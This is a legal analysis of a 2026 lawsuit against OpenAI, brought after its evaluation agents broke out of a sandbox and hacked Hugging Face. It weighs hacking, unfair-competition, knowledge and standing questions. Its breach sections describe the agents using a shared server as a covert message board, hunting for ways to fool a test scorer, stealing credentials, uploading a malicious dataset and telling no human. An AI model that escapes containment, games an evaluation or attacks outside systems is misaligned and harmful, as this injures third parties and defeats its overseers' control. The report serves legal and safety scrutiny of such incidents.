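# The injunction LASST seeks to stop OpenAI's AI agents from accessing computers without authorization

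## The July 2026 breach and how LASST came to sue

In July 2026, AI systems being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that was not involved in the breach, sued OpenAI over it in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorization, either itself or through its AI agents. It is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

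The lawyer Tyler Whitmer founded LASST, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow is its co-counsel. LASST sued both OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose board has a committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as running commands or using websites. OpenAI writes in its developer guide that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Whitmer and Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow later quoted that line in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against several AI companies. The agents in this case were taking a cyber evaluation, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Such a test is supposed to run in a closed environment.

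LASST wants an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies while the case runs, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. LASST relies on two California laws. The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of the Penal Code, is the state's anti-hacking law. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST also needs standing, the legal right to bring a case. Under the UCL, that requires having lost money or property, which is hard to show for a group that was not itself hacked.

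Nearly everything the public knows about the breach comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and one outside inquiry. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and later published a timeline. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed the questions in advance and could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the inquiry's conclusions, apart from gaps flagged in the text.

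### Tests without the usual safeguards

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets software with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The agents were instructed to use only the given flaw.

OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers, the filters meant to keep its models from high-risk cyber activity. OpenAI explained in its technical report that it wanted to measure the most a model could do and then design safeguards to match. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI's customers get. Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet.

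Many of the tasks turned out to have no proper solution. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 in OpenAI's tests, and ExploitGym's creators think that in 30 to 40 percent of cases nobody could exploit the software through the intended flaw. This was unintentional, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. As a result, OpenAI was running very persistent agents on problems they could not solve honestly. Of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves, 93 percent came from the unsolved group.

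The sandbox also had a deliberate opening. OpenAI let agents fetch the software packages they needed for their work from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. Agents in separate sandboxes shared that server and, until July, used the same login. They made contact with each other through the server and also used it to get out of their sandboxes.

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, making the server a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. At about that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, agents doing unrelated work found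 six publicly exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

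The agent activity continued for another week. Late on 4 July its volume knocked out the server, and on 5 July responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and brought up a rebuilt server. It let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported that LASST's lawsuit alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI's chronology supports part of this allegation. By 5 July some of its staff knew that agents had taken over an internal server,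 and a week earlier some knew about the message board. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the message board was, and that nobody at the company connected the agents with an attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

Little evidence is available to check OpenAI's account of who knew what. METR's inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, and nearly all the records METR read date from 7 July or later. When the two reports came out, Fortune (2026) also noted the narrow period these records cover.

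### The intrusion of 10 to 13 July

After OpenAI closed the holes it had found, agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same server software.

METR estimates that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round, each meant to work alone. Late on 8 July one agent started a new message board on the rebuilt server, and within a few hours more than 50 others were posting there. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

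About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with its cyber classifiers off. METR did not test whether those classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave permission to write to the platform and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's servers processed the file, they exposed confidential information, including credentials for the company's live systems. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to work on Hugging Face. At about 16:00 UTC that day, one of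 them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. According to OpenAI, the agents went from access to that one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Over the weekend they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They copied four private code repositories, many more credentials and some private data, including a large file from a user's account. They also used a few other organizations' systems as intermediaries. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

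Hugging Face's later timeline runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

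Why the agents did this is less clear than it first seemed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and that they did not know they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's report a month later repeated only the first part of this account, that the agents were cheating and went online to find the solutions.

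METR had the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model produces while working through a problem, and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how it worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

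METR also found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the others on the board. METR warns that its picture of the agents may be too charitable, because the records were so long that it left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. But a bias in that direction would not produce a finding that the agents knew the attack was out of scope, so on this point METR's evidence looks better than the early press account.

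Neither inquiry suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and the task instructions that METR describes were inconsistent with such an attack.

### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion but did not know which model the system used. It had already reported the breach to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data.

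On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its internal research systems, where agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked out this exchange, in which OpenAI learned that it was responsible, as the best detail of the affair.

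According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert led it to the agents on 19 July, and Hugging Face supplied the connection to the break-in a day later. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a week since Hugging Face had removed them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a separate, later suit, attributes a different account to OpenAI: that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

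OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

### Why the suit came from an outside group

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, since the computers were its own and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Once OpenAI came forward, however, the two companies presented themselves as allies. OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, praised OpenAI's collaboration. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted him as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent"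 on OpenAI's part, and added that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Delangue's remark is weak evidence that the company thinks OpenAI did nothing wrong. It concerns only motive, and a company can be careless without being malicious. He also made it on 21 July, five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the alerts in May, June and early July.

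Whitmer has spoken of "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. One may be that Hugging Face would be suing a customer, since OpenAI uses its services and publishes datasets on its platform. Another may be that a suit would probably draw scrutiny to Hugging Face's own security, because the agents got in through weaknesses, since fixed, in how it processed datasets. These are guesses, but they would apply to many companies in the same position. If they are right, the businesses that AI agents are most likely to break into may often be the ones with the most to lose by suing an AI developer.

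State officials had taken some steps by then. In August, 15 state attorneys general demanded that evidence about the breach be preserved, and Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. These measures protect and gather evidence for a case that a state might later bring. They do not limit what OpenAI may do in its next round of testing, whereas the injunction LASST seeks would.

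LASST sued in September, although OpenAI's agents had never attacked it. Its central claim, as reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

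## The legal claim filed on 29 September 2026

To get the injunction, LASST must show that the entry into Hugging Face's computers broke CDAFA and that OpenAI acted knowingly, since each offense it cites requires knowledge. LASST could not sue under CDAFA directly, so it must enforce the statute through the UCL. To answer the objection that the agents acted on their own, it relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. On the public facts, knowledge is the hardest of these to prove. LASST also makes a separate claim of "unfair" business practices, which might succeed without proof of knowledge.

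### The hacking offenses

In *People v. Lawton* (1996), published by Justia, a California court called CDAFA's offenses "a laundry list of illegal activity", ranging from computer fraud to infecting a computer with a virus. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST cites three of them: getting into a computer without permission, taking or using its data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". The table's wording comes from a copy of section 502 kept by CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 22* (2009), which amended the section.

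| Offense under section 502(c) | What LASST alleges |
|---|---|
| "Knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed any computer" | Agents got into Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access |
| "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data" | Agents took credentials and other confidential data from those servers |
| "Knowingly introduces any computer contaminant into any computer" | Agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made the servers disclose confidential information |

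OpenAI will probably dispute little of the right-hand column, because LASST took much of it from OpenAI's own technical report. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) lists stealing credentials, uploading malicious files and reaching parts of the production infrastructure (the systems that run the live service), which also match what OpenAI and METR have published. It looks equally clear that the agents lacked permission. Hugging Face lets the public upload datasets but not run commands on the servers that process them, and the credentials the agents used belonged to other people.

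CDAFA defines a contaminant broadly, as a set of computer instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information without its owner's permission. Viruses and worms are only examples. A file built to extract secrets from a server fits that definition if it works by giving the server instructions, so the contaminant offense could cover the malicious dataset even though nobody has described it as a virus.

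A difference in wording could matter more. The access offense covers anyone who accesses a computer or "causes" it "to be accessed". The data and contaminant offenses lack that phrase and apply to whoever accesses the computer or introduces the contaminant. If a court treats the agents as software OpenAI used, like a password-guessing program, then OpenAI itself did all three things. If a court treats them as more separate from OpenAI, only the access offense clearly covers the company for setting them going. Unauthorized access is therefore LASST's safest choice, and LASST modeled the order it wants on that offense.

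### Why LASST uses the UCL

CDAFA allows civil suits as well as criminal penalties. Under section 502(e), the owner or lessee of a computer or data can seek compensation and an injunction if a violation caused them damage or loss. Hugging Face could therefore sue directly under CDAFA, but LASST could not because it neither owned nor leased anything that the agents broke into.

The UCL offers a way around this. It covers "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and California courts treat almost any violation of another law by a business as an "unlawful" practice. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999) that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws, so those violations can be the basis for a suit under the UCL itself.

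The other law can be a criminal law that gives the plaintiff no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, which the Penal Code forbids. The Penal Code did not let private parties enforce that ban, but the California Supreme Court let the company do so through the UCL. State officials use the same method. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites the UCL and Penal Code provisions on sexual images in demanding that the AI company xAI stop what its Grok model was doing.

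LASST says it meets the UCL's standing requirement because its staff had to drop other work to deal with the breach. Whether that is enough is a separate dispute.

OpenAI could object that LASST is evading the legislature's choice to give the civil claim to owners and lessees, but this objection looks weak. In *Cel-Tech* the court said that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to get around a law that actually bars the action or permits the conduct. A law does not bar a UCL action merely because it gives the plaintiff no right to sue under it. CDAFA also gives owners and lessees their claim "in addition to any other civil remedy available", so the legislature does not seem to have meant that claim to be the only remedy.

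Under the UCL, LASST still has to prove every element of a CDAFA offense. It only has to show that each element is more likely than not to be true, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove each one beyond reasonable doubt.

### Whether OpenAI knew

According to the guide to California computer crimes on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the accused must have acted "knowingly", which may be harder to establish if the act was an accident. The Penal Code defines the word fairly broadly, which helps LASST. A person acts knowingly if they know the facts that make the act an offense, even if they don't know that it is illegal. Intent to harm isn't necessary either. So OpenAI's description of the attack as unintended, and the statement by Hugging Face's chief executive that there was no malicious intent, help OpenAI only as evidence that its staff did not know what the agents were doing.

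According to Lotz, LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact one suspects.

#### What the staff knew

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, LASST bases its case about the staff on the warnings of May, June and early July. LASST also points to deliberate choices by OpenAI. Lotz reports that these include turning off the agents' cyber safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

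This is good evidence that some people at OpenAI knew its agents could escape and had done so, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face's computers between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI says nobody connected its agents with Hugging Face until 20 July, and no public document contradicts this. LASST's own lawyers, Whitmer and Harrow, wrote in the November complaint for Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs that OpenAI "did not discover" the incident until days after it happened. LASST was not a plaintiff in that case, so the statement does not bind it, but it is difficult to argue both that OpenAI knew of the break-in at the time and that it found out days later.

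There is usually clearer evidence of actual knowledge. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had violated CDAFA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The letter made it hard for Power Ventures to claim it didn't know that it was accessing Facebook's computers without permission. Nobody sent OpenAI such a letter in July, when Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were.

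LASST's claim therefore depends heavily on willful blindness. The best-known test for it comes from a US Supreme Court patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The court said that recklessness, meaning knowledge of a substantial and unjustified risk, is not enough. A California judge applying CDAFA does not have to adopt this test, but under it LASST would need to prove much more than that OpenAI missed a series of warnings.

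The high-probability requirement is the easier one for LASST to meet. By 5 July, responders had seen agents escape their sandboxes and take over an internal server. The models had been trained to be persistent, and OpenAI put them back to work on many of the same tasks. Somebody who knew all of this might well have expected another escape. However, different people may have known about different warnings, and an agent can escape to the internet without breaking into another company.

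Deliberate avoidance is harder to find in the record. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July were inadequate, but they are what a company does when it has noticed a problem and thinks it has fixed it. The best fact for LASST is that agents were using a new message board on the rebuilt server from 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not lead anyone to it for 11 days. OpenAI had just dealt with one secret message board on this server, so it had good reason to look for another. If internal messages show that someone decided not to look, or turned down closer monitoring because of what it might reveal, LASST would have a real case for willful blindness. Without such evidence, OpenAI's conduct looks careless, perhaps seriously so.

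#### Whether knowing of a risk is enough

LASST might argue that OpenAI did not need to know about Hugging Face in particular. The access offense covers "any computer", and someone who releases a computer worm knows it will get into other people's machines without knowing which ones. It would be strange if not knowing which ones protected that person from liability.

An old federal case gives some support for this. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread much further and did much more damage than he expected. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, not the damage. But Morris designed the worm to enter other people's computers. Break-ins at outside companies were a possible result of OpenAI's testing, but OpenAI told its agents to use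 only the flaw supplied with each task, in an environment that was supposed to be closed.

The argument is stronger the more predictable the break-ins were. If OpenAI had known by early July that its agents regularly broke into outside systems, starting another run would look much more like releasing a worm. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST lists an earlier attack, in May, on RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software. But that attack came to light only after July. The same problem affects the episode on 26 May, when agents used exposed tokens on Hugging Face itself. Both incidents would help LASST a great deal if someone at OpenAI noticed them at the time, but very little if OpenAI found them later in old records.

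Other descriptions of the case also suggest carelessness. Law360 summarizes LASST's argument as a claim that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents that it knew were running amok. Failing to rein in an agent is an omission, and OpenAI could have known that its agents were misbehaving without knowing that they had entered a particular kind of place. In the state's own suit, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of agents escaping. OpenAI might have been willfully blind if it saw the signs and chose to ignore them, but not if it missed them. Calling the attack foreseeable means that a careful company would have expected it, whether or not OpenAI did.

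The ordinary meaning of CDAFA's wording requires that OpenAI knew of the access. On the evidence so far, LASST has shown only that OpenAI knew of a serious risk.

#### What the agents knew

LASST could avoid much of this difficulty if the agents' knowledge counted as OpenAI's, because the evidence of what the agents knew is far stronger. METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST quotes an OpenAI blog post in which one agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

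California law already normally treats a company as knowing what its human agents, such as employees, learn in the course of their work and ought to pass on. But the state's Civil Code describes an agent as a person who represents someone else in dealings with others, and an AI system is not legally a person. "Agent" has different technical meanings in AI and in law, so calling an AI system an agent doesn't show that the rule applies to it. A court would have to extend the rule to AI systems, and would first have to decide that the text a model produces while working through a problem is evidence of knowledge.

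The claim comes under the UCL, which may also matter. In *Emery v. Visa International Service Association* (2002), a California appeals court said that a defendant is liable under the UCL only for practices that it personally took part in and had control over. Another appeals court was less strict in *People v. JTH Tax* (2013), holding a tax-preparation company responsible for its franchisees' advertising under ordinary agency rules. OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tasks and ran them on its own computers, so its connection to them is closer than a company's to its franchisees, but its control over them failed.

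LASST quotes METR as finding that "[a]gents did not attempt to notify humans". This makes the agents look worse, but it also supports OpenAI's claim that its staff did not know. LASST can use the finding only if a court is willing to attribute the agents' knowledge to the company.

### What AB 316 does

LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. LASST argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents and "is thus responsible".

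The first part of this is clearly right, since OpenAI trained the models and ran the tests. But AB 316 bars developers only from arguing that the AI system, rather than the company, caused the harm. It does not make them responsible for everything their AI does. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says some AI developers had tried to make this argument.

The law expressly allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments made on 2 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, clarified its effect on these defenses and evidence. A causation defense does not look promising for OpenAI, because the attack would not have happened without its tests. A foreseeability defense does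 not look much better, given what had happened in May and June. OpenAI could point out that the agents got in through weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, but fault on Hugging Face's part would mainly matter in dividing up damages, and LASST isn't asking for any.

AB 316 does not mention knowledge, probably because its drafters had a different kind of case in mind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee began its analysis of the bill with the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Someone suing under that rule has to prove carelessness but not knowledge. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, gives the example of chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm or suicide in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). According to Constantin, LASST says in the complaint that lawmakers passed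 the bill after warnings that AI could act outside human control, which would bring its purpose closer to the Hugging Face breach.

AB 316 bars OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the agents acted by themselves. OpenAI can still deny that anyone at the company knew about the access, and LASST would have to disprove that, because knowledge is part of the CDAFA offense. Similarly, if a company's delivery robot ran into a pedestrian, the company could not defend itself by saying that the robot chose its own route, but the pedestrian would still have to prove that the company was careless, because carelessness is part of that claim.

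LASST could reply that OpenAI's staff did not know because the agents acted without instructions and told nobody, so the two statements amount to the same thing in this case. If companies can rely on such ignorance, AB 316 would be of little use against the most autonomous systems, because their makers know least about what the systems are doing. That is a fair point about policy, and it is close to Whitmer's stated aim, reported by Lotz, of having "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. It is less convincing as a reading of the statute, because the legislature could have written that an AI's conduct or knowledge counts as its developer's but did not.

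AB 316 may have another gap. It bars the defense that the AI autonomously caused harm "to the plaintiff", but the obvious harm in July was to Hugging Face, which isn't the plaintiff. LASST's own harm is the working time its staff spent on the breach, and OpenAI could argue that LASST's managers, rather than any AI, decided how to spend that time. If a court agreed, AB 316 might not apply to the case. LASST would still have the older and simpler argument that people are responsible for the tools they use.

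### The "unfair" claim

The UCL forbids unfair practices as well as unlawful ones, and a practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. According to Lotz, LASST argues that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and that this is fundamentally unfair. OpenAI gets fast, cheap testing and leaves companies like Hugging Face to bear the harm when the tests go wrong.

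As evidence of this attitude, LASST alludes to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense "an immediate leadership priority". LASST complains that OpenAI is telling others to pay for protection against dangers that it helps to create. The letter is weak evidence, because better cyber defense is sensible advice whoever the attacker is, and giving it does not mean that OpenAI refuses to pay for its own mistakes. But the point about costs does not depend on the letter. The California Attorney General makes it more directly, arguing that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

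Whether this is "unfair" depends on which definition a judge uses. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court adopted a strict definition, based on antitrust law, for disputes between competitors and left other cases open. Since then the state's appeals courts have used three tests in consumer cases. The California Supreme Court noted the disagreement in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) but did not settle it. None of the tests was made for a case in which a nonprofit sues over a practice whose victim was neither a competitor nor a consumer.

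The balancing test weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness to the defendant. It would probably suit LASST best, because it lets a judge consider all the circumstances, but much depends on which conduct the judge weighs. Testing how well a model can hack is useful to the public as well as to OpenAI, and OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for running such tests without its usual filters. It is harder to see the value of letting supposedly isolated agents share a server and a login, or of resuming the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over that server. LASST would do better to challenge these decisions than the testing as a whole.

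Other courts require the unfairness to be "tethered" to a policy in some specific law. The obvious choice for LASST is CDAFA itself. The court in *Lawton* noted that the legislature expanded the section in 1987 because it considered the integrity of computers and their data "vital" to the well-being of people and organizations in the state. LASST could argue that OpenAI's testing offended this policy even if nobody knew of the break-in. OpenAI would answer that the same legislature chose to punish only people who act knowingly. This is probably OpenAI's best argument under the tethering test, because a judge may hesitate to use the word "unfair" to remove a requirement the legislature included.

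The third test, from federal consumer protection law, requires that the injury be substantial, that benefits to consumers or competition not outweigh it, and that the victims could not reasonably have avoided it. The injury seems substantial because hundreds of agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for two and a half days, although the company reported that they accessed only a limited set of internal datasets. OpenAI could point to the weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and to the user credentials in a public dataset, as evidence that the injury was avoidable. Hugging Face might have fixed these problems in time, but it had no say in OpenAI's tests and no warning that agents had escaped from them.

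None of these tests requires LASST to prove that OpenAI knew about the access, so the unfairness claim may be more useful than the hacking claim, which has had more attention. But it is also vaguer than the hacking claim, which rests on a specific prohibition in CDAFA. To find OpenAI's testing unfair, a judge would have to decide how careful an AI developer ought to be, with little precedent to go on.

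### OpenAI's response and outside views

OpenAI first responded publicly by calling the claim "completely without merit". Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri also told WIRED that Hugging Face "was a serious incident" and that the company had taken "a series of actions in response", according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI gave CNBC almost the same statement. The statement contains no legal argument, so it is unclear whether OpenAI plans to focus on knowledge, LASST's right to sue or something else. It is consistent with OpenAI's earlier comments. The company accepts that the incident was serious and its own doing, but denies that this gives LASST a case.

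Some officials had already suggested that OpenAI might have broken the law. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the August letter in which 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told OpenAI to keep its evidence. Writing before OpenAI and METR had published their reports, they described "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and said that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", but did not conclude that it had.

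The London law firm Mishcon de Reya came closer to the central difficulty in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, although it was writing about Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. The firm says hacking law ordinarily covers acts such as using stolen credentials and exploiting vulnerabilities, but that the law is "less straightforward" if OpenAI was negligent or reckless in designing or containing the system. It sees a possible gap in the legislation, because negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm to other people's computers may not be an offense. CDAFA has a similar gap because it was also written to cover people who know that they are breaking in.

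No earlier decision settles whether a court can close that gap for AI agents. According to Constantin, CNBC reported that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm its rogue systems caused.

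## Whether LASST is entitled to bring the case

Before a judge considers any order against OpenAI, LASST has to show it has standing under the UCL. If it can't, the case could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. LASST cannot sue directly under CDAFA because none of the computers or data belonged to it.

Until 2004, standing would hardly have been an issue. The UCL then let anyone sue who was "acting for the interests of itself, its members or the general public", even if the practice had not harmed them. The California Supreme Court decided *Stop Youth Addiction*, the cigarette case that supports LASST's use of the Penal Code, under this rule. But businesses complained that lawyers were using the rule to bring frivolous suits without a client or evidence of harm, and in 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 64 to limit it.

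Public prosecutors can sue without having lost anything. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". The plaintiff must also have suffered an "injury in fact", meaning a harm to itself that is real, not hypothetical.

LASST claims it lost staff time. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says in its complaint that briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public on the breach took "dozens of hours of work" away from its other projects. LASST had given three of these briefings by the time it sued.

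### What the California Supreme Court decided in 2023

The leading decision on whether staff time counts is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*, which Justice Evans (2023) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court. The California Medical Association, a doctors' organization, objected to a policy of the health insurer Aetna. Aetna wanted doctors in its network to refer fewer patients to providers outside it, and threatened to drop those who wouldn't comply. The association believed this interfered with doctors' medical judgment.

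The policy did not apply to the association, and since Proposition 64 an organization cannot base its standing on harm to its members. The association instead based its standing on the time its own staff had spent responding to the policy, which its general counsel estimated at 200 to 250 hours. The staff had investigated the policy, written a three-page guide for doctors, dealt with Aetna on doctors' behalf and asked two state regulators to act.

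Two lower courts ruled for Aetna. The appeals court said the association typically gave its members this kind of support, and that if such work counted, any group could claim standing by doing its normal advocacy. The Supreme Court disagreed. An organization has limited staff hours, so fighting an unlawful practice takes time from other work. That is an economic loss even if the staff would have been paid the same salaries anyway.

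The court repeated its earlier statement that an "identifiable trifle" of loss is enough, so it should not matter that LASST claims dozens of hours rather than hundreds. The plaintiff also does not need to have done business with the defendant.

But the court required the organization to have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and to have spent the time responding to a practice that threatened that mission. Time spent on a UCL lawsuit, including preparing for one, does not count. The court found the association's evidence on these conditions good enough to go to trial, but did not finally decide whether the association had met them.

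### LASST's mission

LASST had its mission before July 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Lawyer* (2026), a job notice from 5 January, describes a small team that uses "legal advocacy" to make science and technology safer. It lists "AI-induced catastrophes" among the things LASST wants to prevent.

OpenAI could argue that LASST's mission is to bring lawsuits. The court stressed that the doctors' association had not been "formed for the purpose of UCL litigation". LASST's fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, by contrast, describes it as working "through US courts and public advocacy". In November, LASST's lawyers brought another UCL suit on behalf of Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits.

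I don't think this objection gets far.

A group can sue often without existing to bring UCL suits, and LASST's aim of preventing pandemics and AI disasters doesn't depend on the UCL. The court also relied on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), in which a group that had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras found a restaurant still serving it. The group's staff spent months urging the local authorities to enforce the ban, and an appeals court held that the time they spent gave the group standing.

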